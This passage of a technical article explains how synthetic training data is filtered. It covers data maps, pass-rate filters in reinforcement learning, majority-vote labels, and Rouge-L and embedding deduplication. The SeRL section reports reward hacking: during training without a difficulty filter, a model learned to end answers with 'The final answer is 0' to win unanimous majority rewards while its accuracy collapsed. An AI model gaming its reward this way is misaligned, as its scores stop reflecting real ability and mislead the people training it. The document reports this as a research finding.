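Selecting for variability can therefore increase the share of wrong labels. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are mislabelled, and 60% of those but only 30% of the others rank among the most ambiguous, a filter that selects the most ambiguous candidates keeps 60 wrong examples and 270 right ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 18%. These proportions are invented, but flipping labels in WinoGrande did raise variability somewhat.

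Correctness, a third measure from data maps, gives some protection. It is the share of epochs in which the model ranks the recorded label first. An isolated wrong label contradicts what the model learns from the rest of the data, so its correctness tends to be low. Keeping only examples with high correctness removes many such errors, but it also removes the second review. And it can't catch a mistake that the generator makes so regularly that the model learns it as a rule.

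### Data maps of synthetic examples

In September 2026, Lago and colleagues compared these measures on data whose labels came entirely from language models. Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Olmo-3 (7 billion), Qwen-3 (8 billion) and three sizes of Gemma-3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) generated examples for four tasks: rating film reviews on a five-point scale, as in the dataset SST-5; labelling the emotions in tweets; tagging each word with its part of speech; and parsing, which means identifying the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They also had a dataset labelled by people for each task.

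They used four prompts. The first described the task and the usual length of an example, and the second added two human-written examples. The third showed two easy, two ambiguous and two hard examples instead. The fourth was the third plus an instruction to write only ambiguous examples.

In RoBERTa's data maps, most of the synthetic reviews and tweets were easier than the human ones. But Gemma 27B produced almost no easy examples for parsing, probably because its parses were often wrong. The researchers had to repair many of the trees before they could use them.

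### Which third of the data to train on

Lago and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large, which was also the scoring model, on different thirds of each dataset, using examples from the third prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent for review ratings, first on SST-5's own test set and then on Yelp reviews, the out-of-distribution test. The last column is for reviews that people wrote and labelled.

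| Training data | Llama | Olmo | Qwen | Gemma 12B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 40.7 / 38.9 | 43.0 / 37.6 | 40.4 / 38.7 | 38.3 / 44.1 | 58.1 / 57.1 |
| Random third | 37.0 / 38.6 | 17.6 / 20.0 | 37.0 / 39.3 | 38.7 / 46.3 | 54.2 / 56.6 |
| Highest correctness | 39.0 / 41.5 | 38.3 / 38.3 | 35.5 / 31.8 | 42.4 / 47.6 | 59.3 / 58.9 |
| Highest confidence | 17.6 / 20.0 | 38.6 / 31.6 | 28.9 / 22.1 | 19.9 / 23.0 | 56.5 / 57.3 |
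| Highest variability | 17.6 / 20.0 | 38.2 / 33.7 | 36.8 / 37.6 | 38.9 / 44.7 | 51.6 / 53.0 |
| Lowest confidence | 37.9 / 35.7 | 12.6 / 20.0 | 18.1 / 20.0 | 37.6 / 49.8 | 33.2 / 34.4 |
| Lowest correctness | 23.1 / 20.0 | 37.9 / 28.9 | 33.3 / 37.3 | 42.0 / 48.0 | 30.2 / 36.5 |

The third of the examples with the highest correctness beat a random third on both tests for Llama, Olmo and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Selecting by confidence did badly, even though confidence and correctness are closely related. An example has perfect correctness if its label gets the highest probability in every epoch, even by a small margin. The high-correctness third can therefore include examples that were fairly difficult for the model, whereas the high-confidence third consists of the easiest ones.

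Six runs scored exactly 20.0% on Yelp. A model that gave every review the same rating would get that score on a test with equal numbers of each of the five ratings, so these runs probably failed to learn anything. No high-correctness run failed in this way, which accounts for much of that method's good record. On SST-5's own test, the high-correctness third was well ahead of the high-variability third for Gemma (42.4% to 38.9%), level with it for Olmo and slightly behind it for Qwen. Llama's high-variability run was one of the failures. For Gemma, the third with the lowest correctness did about as well as the third with the highest.

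The other tasks give the method more support. Emotion predictions were scored out of 100 by their overlap with the recorded emotions. Training on Qwen's high-correctness third scored 49.0, compared with 38.5 for a random third and 40.8 for the full set. Selection also helped with Llama's and Gemma's data, but with Olmo's it scored one point lower than a random third. For part-of-speech tagging, selection made little difference with Qwen's or Gemma's data, but with Olmo's it raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.2%, above the 71.9% from the full set. Olmo's tags gave the worst results before selection, so the filter probably removed wrong tags. Parsing accuracy stayed low with every selection, reaching at most 24.9% with synthetic data, compared with 93.2% with human data.

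Easy human reviews were still useful for training. A model trained on the most confident third scored 56.5%, better than one trained on a random third, whereas the same selection from Llama's or Gemma's reviews produced a model that scored below 20%. This may be because easy human reviews still differ a good deal from one another, while a generator's easiest reviews are variations on a few stock phrases. Easy human data did worse than a random selection in parsing, where the most confident third scored 87.5%, a random third 92.1% and the most variable third 92.6%.

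The advantage of high correctness also depended on the language when Lago and colleagues repeated the work in Spanish and French. Averaged over the four generators, scores on Spanish review ratings were higher with the high-variability third (39.0%) than with the high-correctness third (37.7%), and high variability also did better on Yelp. High correctness is a sensible first choice when nobody has checked the labels, but developers still need to test it before adopting it.

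### Asking for ambiguity and changing the scoring model

If a generator could write ambiguous examples on request, developers would need less filtering. Lago and colleagues compared the variability of examples from the fourth prompt, which asks for ambiguous examples, with those from the first. They used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that an example from one set scores higher than an example from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. For review ratings, the fourth prompt raised variability with five of the six generators, but the effect was never larger than 0.24. For emotions, the effect ranged from −0.24 for Llama to 0.20 for Olmo, so a developer could not have known beforehand whether the prompt would raise or lower variability.

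The scoring model mattered more for synthetic reviews than for human ones. The researchers replaced RoBERTa with BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and a model based on Llama, and compared each example's position on the map. Most examples moved only a little. Human examples shifted in all directions, but for synthetic ones, model confidence tended either to rise and vary less or to fall and vary more, so some were distinctly easier for one model and others for another. A filter tuned with one scoring model may therefore choose synthetic examples that are less suitable for training a different model.

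### Counting correct answers

For a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming exercise, developers can measure difficulty without a training run. They have the model answer the problem several times and calculate the share of right answers, called the pass rate, p. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p). With 4 of 8 answers right, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. With 7 of 8 right it is about 0.11, and with 8 of 8 it is zero.

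The variance matters because of how developers now train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When 4 of 8 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. When 7 of 8 are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The average size of the advantages falls from 1 to 0.66, so the signal shrinks more slowly than the variance of the rewards. When all 8 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every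 advantage is zero and the time taken to generate the answers produces no training signal.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, also give a theoretical reason to prefer middling problems. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the initial model. They measure how far the initial model is from the best one possible under that penalty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and derive

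divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is greatest at p = 0.5, but the inequality is an approximation that is good only when β is large. The exact divergence is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 4.3, far below the minimum of 12.5 that the inequality gives. At p = 0.1 it is 6.7, which would mean the model can learn more from the harder problem. The case for choosing problems of medium difficulty therefore rests on the vanishing advantages and on experiments.

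### Pass-rate filters with known answers

Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, on competition problems with known answers. At each training step, the model answered each problem 16 times. The researchers dropped problems whose pass rate fell outside a chosen band and drew replacements until the batch held 16 problems. They averaged the model's scores over five sets of maths problems.

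| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those with no right answers | 24.9 |
| All except those with only right answers | 24.2 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

(The 27.3 seems to be a mistake, since the five scores behind it average 28.1.) A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 39.6 to 41.8 with the 0.3–0.7 band. The narrowest band needed so many extra answers to fill each batch that training could take longer overall.

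Filters that removed only hard or only easy problems did worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. But problems that the model always gets wrong contribute almost nothing to training, so replacing them should have done little harm, and the average score still fell by 1.4 points. Some of that drop is probably chance, because one of the five tests is a 30-question set from the American competition AIME, on which a single question moves the overall average by 0.7 points.

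In a larger experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, removed only the problems for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, and replaced them with new ones, which they call dynamic sampling. As training went on, the model answered more and more problems perfectly, so without replacement each batch would have had fewer useful problems. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 problems from the web and competition sites, with 16 answers to each. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. They added dynamic sampling last, and its share of the gain might have been different in another order.

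*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that sampling the same number of answers for every problem makes *DAPO*'s filter discard hard problems from which the model could have learned. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of cases, and the filter will then discard the problem. *Reinforce-Ada* gives hard problems more attempts instead. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that after about 75 steps a model trained with dynamic sampling did worse than one trained without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a problem's correct answers and leave the bad ones, but this doesn't fit the method Yu and colleagues describe, which discards whole groups of answers. The result is still a reason to compare runs with and without the filter.

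In both experiments, people had supplied the problems and answers, so a low pass rate usually meant that a problem was hard. When a model writes the problem and nobody knows the answer, a low pass rate may also mean that the problem makes no sense.

### When the majority supplies the answer

In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used majority votes in place of known answers. Their model starts from 500 maths problems and writes new ones throughout training. It answers each new problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and others earn 0. The filter keeps a problem only if the majority's share of the answers lies between a lower and an upper limit. Other filters remove problems that are too long, too short, about pictures, or too similar in wording to earlier ones, as measured by Rouge-L.

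The majority's share measures agreement, so it can overstate how often the model succeeds. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, but five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. The majority's share is 63%, so the problem appears to be usefully difficult. With 12 as the label, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29, so training makes the model less likely to solve the problem. The filter can't detect this, because the counts would be the same if 12 were right.

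Majority votes work well when the model is usually right. Fang and colleagues trained two models on the human-written problems of the MATH dataset, once with the true answers and once with majority-vote answers. On MATH-500, a test of 500 similar problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.7% with true answers and 49.8% with votes, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.8% and 75.4%. When Llama trained on problems it had generated itself, with all the filters applied, its score rose from 47.6% to 52.6% in three rounds.

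Without the difficulty filter, Llama's score fell to 11.6%. Removing any one of the other filters left it at 47.6% or above. The average reward kept rising during the failed run, but accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The model had started ending its solutions with "The final answer is 0", often after sound reasoning. If all its attempts end in 0, that becomes the majority answer and every attempt earns full reward.

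Fang and colleagues trace the collapse to problems so hard that the model's answers were inconsistent, which the lower limit removes. But the upper limit would also have removed problems where every answer was 0, because their majority share is 100%. The experiment dropped both limits at once, so it doesn't show which one matters more. The training method probably made the collapse worse. Under GRPO, a unanimous group has no effect on training, but this experiment used Reinforce++, which compares each answer with the answers to all the problems in a batch. A unanimous 0 then gets an above-average reward, so the model becomes more likely to answer 0.

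### Falling label accuracy in R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no starting problems. Two copies of one model take turns in training. The challenger learns to write problems on which the solver's answers are divided, and the solver then trains on a selection of them. In each round, the challenger writes 8,000 candidates, the solver answers each one 10 times, and the filter keeps a problem if 3 to 7 of its answers match the most common one. Fewer than 3 matches often means that the question is ambiguous or badly posed, so the lower limit is also a rough check on quality.

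Removing this filter from a run with Qwen3-4B-Base lowered the average score on maths tests from 49.07 to 47.35, and on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69. (The paper's text describes the second drop as more than 6 points, but the figures differ by 4.46.) The model trained without the filter still scored higher than the untrained model, which averaged 42.57 on maths and 26.34 on general reasoning, but the gain in general reasoning was very small.

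Keeping problems with middling agreement favors those whose labels are in doubt, because a majority vote is less trustworthy when 5 of 10 answers agree than when 9 do. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to produce reference answers. The solver's majority answer was right for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third, as the challenger wrote harder problems.

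After several rounds the solver itself got worse, but wrong labels don't fully explain when the decline began. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed best after the first round, when label accuracy was 70.6% as judged by Google's Gemini. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until accuracy was down to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses diversity and exaggerates its own biases. Results were worse when a single model was both challenger and solver. Label accuracy was 32.6% by the third round, and performance fell after the first.

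Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tried to reduce this dependence on one model's answers. They kept R-Zero's reward for divided answers but added a reward for problems on which three solvers disagree. Two solvers are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a Llama model. If both Qwen solvers always answer A and Llama always answers B, a filter based on any one solver would classify the problem as easy because that solver's answers are consistent. The new reward gives this split 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

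The average on three sets of competition problems rose from 44.35 to 45.69, but the score on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, fell by 0.60. Part of the small gain may come from an extra round of challenger training that the new method included and the R-Zero baseline didn't. The majority still supplied the labels, and disagreement between models can come from a badly posed question as easily as from a hard one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises the related objection, for models that learn to use image tools, that a divided vote shows the solver is confused but doesn't show that the problem would teach it to use a tool.

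### Instructions without a single right answer

Votes need answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays, advice and most conversation. For such tasks, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodecLM*, compared a strong model with the weaker one they wanted to train. Both answer an instruction, and the strong model scores the two answers. The gap is

gap = score of the strong model's answer − score of the weaker model's answer

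If the gap between the two answers' scores is larger than a threshold, the instruction goes into the training set with the better answer. If the two answers are about equally good, the strong model rewrites the instruction to make it harder, and the comparison starts again. The researchers scored each pair twice with the answers in opposite orders, because judge models can favour whichever answer comes first. They did not remove another possible bias, which is that the strong model judges its own answer against the other one, so a preference for its own style would look like a difference in quality.

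## Dropping near-duplicate instructions by Rouge-L

A difficulty filter may keep many versions of the same problem if that problem is suitably hard. Self-Instruct removes such repeats with Rouge-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Rouge-L was developed in 2004 to grade machine-written summaries against human ones.

### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting words without reordering the rest. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest one that both contain. For "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the old sea", it is the six words "write a poem about the sea", which don't appear consecutively in either text.

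A program finds the length by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length for the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other, with L(i, 0) and L(0, j) equal to zero. Then:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if word i of the first text is the same as word j of the second

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1), otherwise

The last entry in the table is the length for the full texts, L. If the texts have m and n words, Rouge-L gives three numbers:

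precision: P = L / m

recall: R = L / n

F-score: F = 2PR / (P + R) = 2L / (m + n)

The last step follows because 2PR is 2L²/(mn) and P + R is L(m + n)/(mn). In summary grading, precision is the share of the machine's words that match the human summary, and recall is the share of the human summary's words that the machine reproduced. A more general formula, (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P), gives recall more weight when β is above 1. Neither of the two instructions is a reference, so the balanced version with β = 1 makes more sense here. It gives the same score whichever instruction comes first.

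### What a threshold of 0.7 removes

Suppose the pool already contains "Write a poem about the sea", and the filter drops anything that scores 0.7 or more against it.

| New instruction | Shared words | F-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the war | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | dropped |
| Write a story about the war | 4 | 8/12 = 0.67 | kept |
| Write a poem about the sea that a child could learn by heart | 6 | 12/19 = 0.63 | kept |
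| Compose verses on the ocean | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | kept |

If the existing instruction is "Write a poem about the sea", the filter drops "Write a poem about the war" because five of its six words match, even though the topic is new and would need a different answer. The filter keeps "Compose verses on the ocean", which is the same task as the original, because the only word they share is "the". Rouge-L gives "the" as much weight as "poem" or "sea".

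The same weakness appears when researchers use Rouge-L to grade answers. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 37.5% of correct answers scored below 20 out of 100, and some answers with the same meaning as the reference scored 0. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, avoids some of these mistakes.

The score also depends on instruction length. If two instructions have n words each and differ in k of them, the F-score is 1 − k/n. Changing one word of a three-word instruction gives 0.67, so "Translate this article" can join a pool that contains "Summarize this article". Changing four words of a sixteen-word instruction still gives 0.75, even if those words specify the topic, format, language and intended reader. The rule is therefore most likely to reject long instructions that follow a template.

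Two instructions can't reach a Rouge-L score of 0.7 if one is more than about 1.86 times as long as the other, even if the longer one contains the shorter one word for word.

### The Self-Instruct pipeline

The pipeline that Wang and colleagues built works as follows:

1. The pool starts with 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote. Each has an instruction and one worked example. Of these, 25 are classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers.
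2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8, and GPT-3 continues the list from Task 9. Generation stops at Task 16 at the latest, so a prompt yields at most seven new instructions.
3. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, after seeing 12 examples that are and 19 that are not.
4. GPT-3 writes instances of the task, each with an output and, where the task needs one, an input. It usually writes the input first. For classification tasks it starts with the answer and then writes an input to fit, because inputs written first tended towards one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
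5. Filters remove repeats and obvious failures, and the surviving tasks join the pool, where later prompts can draw on them.

A new instruction enters the pool only if its Rouge-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. A keyword check rejects instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since GPT-3 could not process pictures. The check would also reject a request to define a graph in mathematics. Other rules remove instructions that are too long or too short, and outputs that just repeat the input.

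Consistency checks remove exact copies of an instance and instances with the same input but different outputs. This last rule comes closest to a test of correctness, because two conflicting answers to a factual question can't both be right. It applies only when GPT-3 generates the same input more than once.

### Order and cost

The order in which instructions arrive can change how many survive, as well as which ones. Take these three:

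- A: Write a poem about the sea
- B: Write a story about the sea
- C: Write a story about the war

The order in which instructions arrive can change how many the filter keeps. Among candidates A, B and C, the Rouge-L score is 0.83 for A and B, 0.83 for B and C, and 0.67 for A and C. If A arrives first, the filter keeps A and C and drops B, but if B arrives first, it keeps only B.

The order in which instructions are accepted can also influence what GPT-3 writes later, because each prompt includes two previously generated instructions. The human seeds always come first, so a generated instruction can never replace a seed it closely resembles.

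The filter compares each new instruction with all those already in the pool, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. The 52,445 instructions that Self-Instruct kept required about 1.4 billion comparisons, and rejected candidates add to that total. Each comparison takes little compute, since two sixteen-word instructions need a table of only 256 entries.

Alpaca's developers used the Self-Instruct recipe for their 2023 model. A copy of the Alpaca code on the hosting site Hack Liberty computes the F-score between each candidate and every instruction in the pool, dividing the work among several processors, and skips the candidate if the highest score is above 0.7. *SeDi-Instruct* gives a version that stops at the first score above the threshold, which saves time on rejected candidates, but accepted ones must still be compared with the whole pool.

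The filter also discards a larger share of new instructions as the pool grows, because each one has to differ from more existing instructions. *SeDi-Instruct* measured this increase in the original method, which had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000.

### Varied instructions and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues spent about $600 on generation and ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. The instructions averaged 15.9 words. To see how varied the instructions were, they extracted the main verb and its object from the 26,559 that had this simple structure. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the whole dataset.

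The filter raises variety by construction, because it removes the candidates whose wording is closest to something in the pool. How much it raised variety here is unknown, since there is no matching figure for GPT-3's unfiltered output. Sets of instructions that pass the same filter can still differ widely in variety. *REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of pipeline with smaller models, using the original 175 seeds and the 0.7 rule, until each had produced 15,000 instructions. Counting different verb-object pairs as a measure of the kinds of task covered, LLaMA 2 7B's instructions contained 828 and Mistral 7B's contained 467.

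Filtering within one dataset doesn't prevent overlap between datasets. Roy and colleagues compared each of their instructions with the most similar one in the original Self-Instruct data, and the average Rouge-L score was about 0.62. They take this as a sign that small models can write good instructions. It also means that pooling the datasets would add less variety than expected from their combined size.

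One of the Self-Instruct researchers checked the quality of 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each. Roy and colleagues later did a similar check of 100 instructions from each of their models. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Question | GPT-3 | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction a valid task? | 92 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79 | 81 | 83 | 76 |
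| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58 | 58 | 65 | 64 |

Only 54% of the GPT-3 examples were valid in all three parts. With a sample of 200, that figure could be off by about seven points. If the 54% figure is right, roughly 24,000 of the 52,445 instructions have a faulty example.

All four generators were much better at generating tasks than at completing them, and a near-duplicate filter can't catch the bad outputs because it compares only instructions. One instruction in the GPT-3 data was "What is your salary?", and the output was a fragment of Python code that returns a variable called salary. Another example was a question about which of six job candidates had the highest salary. It listed some unexplained numbers for each candidate and gave the answer "Highest salary". Both examples passed the filter because their instructions weren't close to any others in the pool. A nonsensical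 instruction may be more likely to pass than a sensible one, since strange wording rarely matches anything.

Wang and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still be useful because most have the right format or are partly correct. This is plausible for GPT-3, which had to learn how to respond to instructions. The argument is weaker for a model that already knows how to respond and needs correct information.

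### What the benchmark gain measures

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the generated data for two epochs and tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions. The test covered 119 tasks the model had not trained on, with 100 items each. The benchmark also uses Rouge-L, to compare the model's response with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

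| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no further training | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on data from T0, an earlier instruction-following model | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and those tasks | 51.6 |

InstructGPT was OpenAI's own instruction-following version of GPT-3, which the company had trained with human-written data.

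The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 measures the effect of the whole pipeline, including the human seeds, the prompts, all the filters and the training. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered instructions, so the share of the 33.1-point gain that came from removing near-duplicates is unknown. It was probably small, because any reasonable set of examples would have taught GPT-3 a great deal. Before this training, the model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Training it on the T0 data, which came from existing human-made datasets, brought it within two points of the Self-Instruct result.

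The recipe doesn't guarantee such a gain with other models. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 2 7B scored 6.0 on the same 119 tasks after training on 15,000 Self-Instruct examples that it had generated, and 6.2 with their modified method. Their best model reached 6.6. These scores are so low that the data may not be the cause. Overly long responses, for example, would have very low precision even if they contained the right answer.

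Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the score stopped improving after a few hundred instructions. For a second test, they wrote 252 everyday tasks, such as writing emails and planning trips, and had people rate the responses. Those ratings improved up to about 16,000 instructions and then almost levelled off, so the remaining 36,000 or so added little. The subsets came from data that had already been filtered, so the experiment doesn't show whether near-duplicates would have done harm. It does suggest that, past a certain point, adding more instructions helps very little even when they are worded differently.

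GPT-3 did 10% better on the everyday tasks when it was trained on outputs from a stronger model (text-davinci-003) instead of the original outputs, with the same instructions and inputs. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's style or level of detail as well as from fewer errors. Replacing the outputs helped more than tripling the number of instructions from 16,000.

### Loosening the threshold

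*SeDi-Instruct* raises the Rouge-L threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, which cuts the share of discarded candidates from about half to about a fifth. Keeping 80% instead of 50% should reduce the number of candidates needed by 37.5%. In practice, collecting 10,000 instructions that passed the filter took 36% fewer calls to the generator, GPT-3.5.

A looser threshold lets in more instructions with similar wording. To stop these from clustering together during training, *SeDi-Instruct* balances each batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. For a batch size of 16, it turns each instruction into a vector and compresses the vector to four numbers. The signs of these numbers have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and each combination defines a group. Each batch takes one instruction from every group, so each update uses a wide range of instructions.

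*SeDi-Instruct* also replaces seeds as it runs. It scores each seed by the share of instructions generated from it that pass the filter, and removes seeds that score low. New seeds come from batches that produced large updates during training. "Sort the given list ascendingly" scored 0.62, compared with 0.80 for a seed about writing a recommendation letter. The other low-scoring examples were also technical, and the other high-scoring ones called for explanation or imagination. A likely reason is that there are a limited number of ways to ask for a sorted list. If so, a near-duplicate filter also reduces the share of technical tasks in the data.

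The experiment compared two copies of Llama-3-8B, each trained on 30,164 instructions. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of the model's responses that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, and the other three tests are multiple-choice.

| Test | Self-Instruct | SeDi-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| MMLU | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| HellaSwag | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| ARC | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Average | 46.1 | 46.9 |

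The paper describes this as a 5.2% improvement in accuracy, which matches the average of the four relative gains. Most of that comes from AlpacaEval, where a very low starting score makes a 0.8-point rise a 17% increase. The average score rose by less than one point. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the data instead of GPT-3.5, both methods scored lower but the gap between them widened, with averages of about 43.3 for Self-Instruct and 45.4 for *SeDi-Instruct*.

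The lower cost is well supported, since it follows almost directly from the higher yield. The effect on performance is harder to interpret because the threshold, the batches and the seeds all changed at once. Loosening the threshold might have had no effect, or it might have hurt performance while the other two changes made up for it, so a developer who only raises the threshold to 0.85 may not get the same scores.

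### Where the 0.7 rule survives

Self-Instruct spread quickly because it was cheap and easy to copy. *Alpaca* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes a model made by training Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003. Its developers started from the same 175 seeds and simplified the pipeline. Their code keeps the 0.7 threshold but accepts instructions that score exactly 0.7, which Self-Instruct rejects. Two ten-word instructions with seven words in common would get that score.

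*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) adapts the method to Slovene, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each generating about half of the data. The pipeline works from topics and source documents instead of fixed seeds, but it still uses Rouge-L to compare new instructions with earlier ones. Slovene nouns and adjectives change their endings with case and number. Rouge-L treats two forms of the same noun as different words unless a program first reduces them to a common stem, so a threshold chosen for English will probably let more near-duplicates through.

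Nobody seems to have justified the threshold of 0.7. Wang and colleagues state it without giving a reason or comparing it with others. Roy and colleagues adopt it because Self-Instruct used it. *SeDi-Instruct* calls it relatively tight and shows its drawbacks, but doesn't test it separately from the other changes. A proper test would train the same model on equally large sets filtered at, say, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85, and on an unfiltered set.

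There is some evidence that removing near-duplicates helps. Fang and colleagues, whose model wrote its own maths problems and learned from majority votes, repeated the training with one filter missing each time, keeping the number of steps the same. The table leaves out the run without the difficulty filter, which collapsed for other reasons. TabMWP is a set of word problems with tables, and the average covers five maths tests.

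| Filters used | MATH-500 | TabMWP | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.6 | 70.6 | 54.7 |
| No similarity filter | 48.8 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| No keyword filter | 48.0 | 62.5 | 51.3 |
| No length filter | 47.6 | 60.1 | 50.9 |

Removing the Rouge-L filter lowered the average by 2.8 points. Removing the simple keyword and length checks lowered it slightly more, although differences of a point or less between training runs could be chance. The filter may matter more here than in Self-Instruct, because this model generated new problems throughout training and used some of its recent ones as examples. Without a similarity check, one common type of problem could crowd out the others.

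## Measuring similarity by meaning instead of shared words

Because Rouge-L misses repeats that use different words, later pipelines often compare embeddings instead. They treat two texts as near-duplicates if their embedding vectors point in almost the same direction.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text of any length into a vector, a list with a fixed number of values, usually several hundred or a few thousand. It computes a vector for each word or word fragment using the surrounding text, then typically averages these into one vector for the whole text. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, until those pairs have similar vectors and unrelated texts have different ones.

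For two vectors a and b with d numbers each, the usual comparison is

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d·b_d) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

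*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* uses this test on packaging ideas, exam questions and creative writing prompts. The pipeline stores a vector of 1,536 numbers for every text it accepts, and rejects a new text if its vector's similarity to any stored vector is above 0.85. Embedding 1,000 texts cost less than one cent.

### Errors that embeddings repair and errors they add

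"Smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" have a Rouge-L score of 0 because they share no words, but *Dynamic Context Evolution* describes their embeddings as nearly identical. Embeddings should also work better in languages such as Slovene, because a model that has learned the language usually gives two forms of the same noun similar vectors. And they can match a short instruction with a much longer version of it, which Rouge-L can't do at a threshold of 0.7.

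Embeddings are less good at capturing a small detail that changes the answer. For example, the answer to "In how many ways can 8 rooks stand on a chessboard so that none attacks another?" is 40,320. With 9 rooks, the answer is 0, and finding it takes different mathematics. The two questions have almost the same meaning, so a filter would probably merge them.

Rouge-L makes this mistake too, since 15 of the 16 words match and the score is 0.94. But it keeps both "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?", which score 0.67 and have different answers (91 is 7 × 13, and 97 is prime). The embeddings of these two questions are likely to be very close. Developers can guard against this mistake by merging two problems only if their numbers also match, but they will then keep many problems that differ only in unimportant numbers.

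Embeddings can also miss repetition. A problem about a train's speed and one about a typist's speed may need the same calculation, but their subjects differ, so their vectors do too.

### MinHash for very large sets

Comparing every pair becomes impractical with very large datasets, even if each comparison takes little compute. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.35 billion generated texts, which would form about 900 quadrillion pairs. MinHash, a technique from the 1990s, finds pairs that probably share a lot of wording without comparing every pair.

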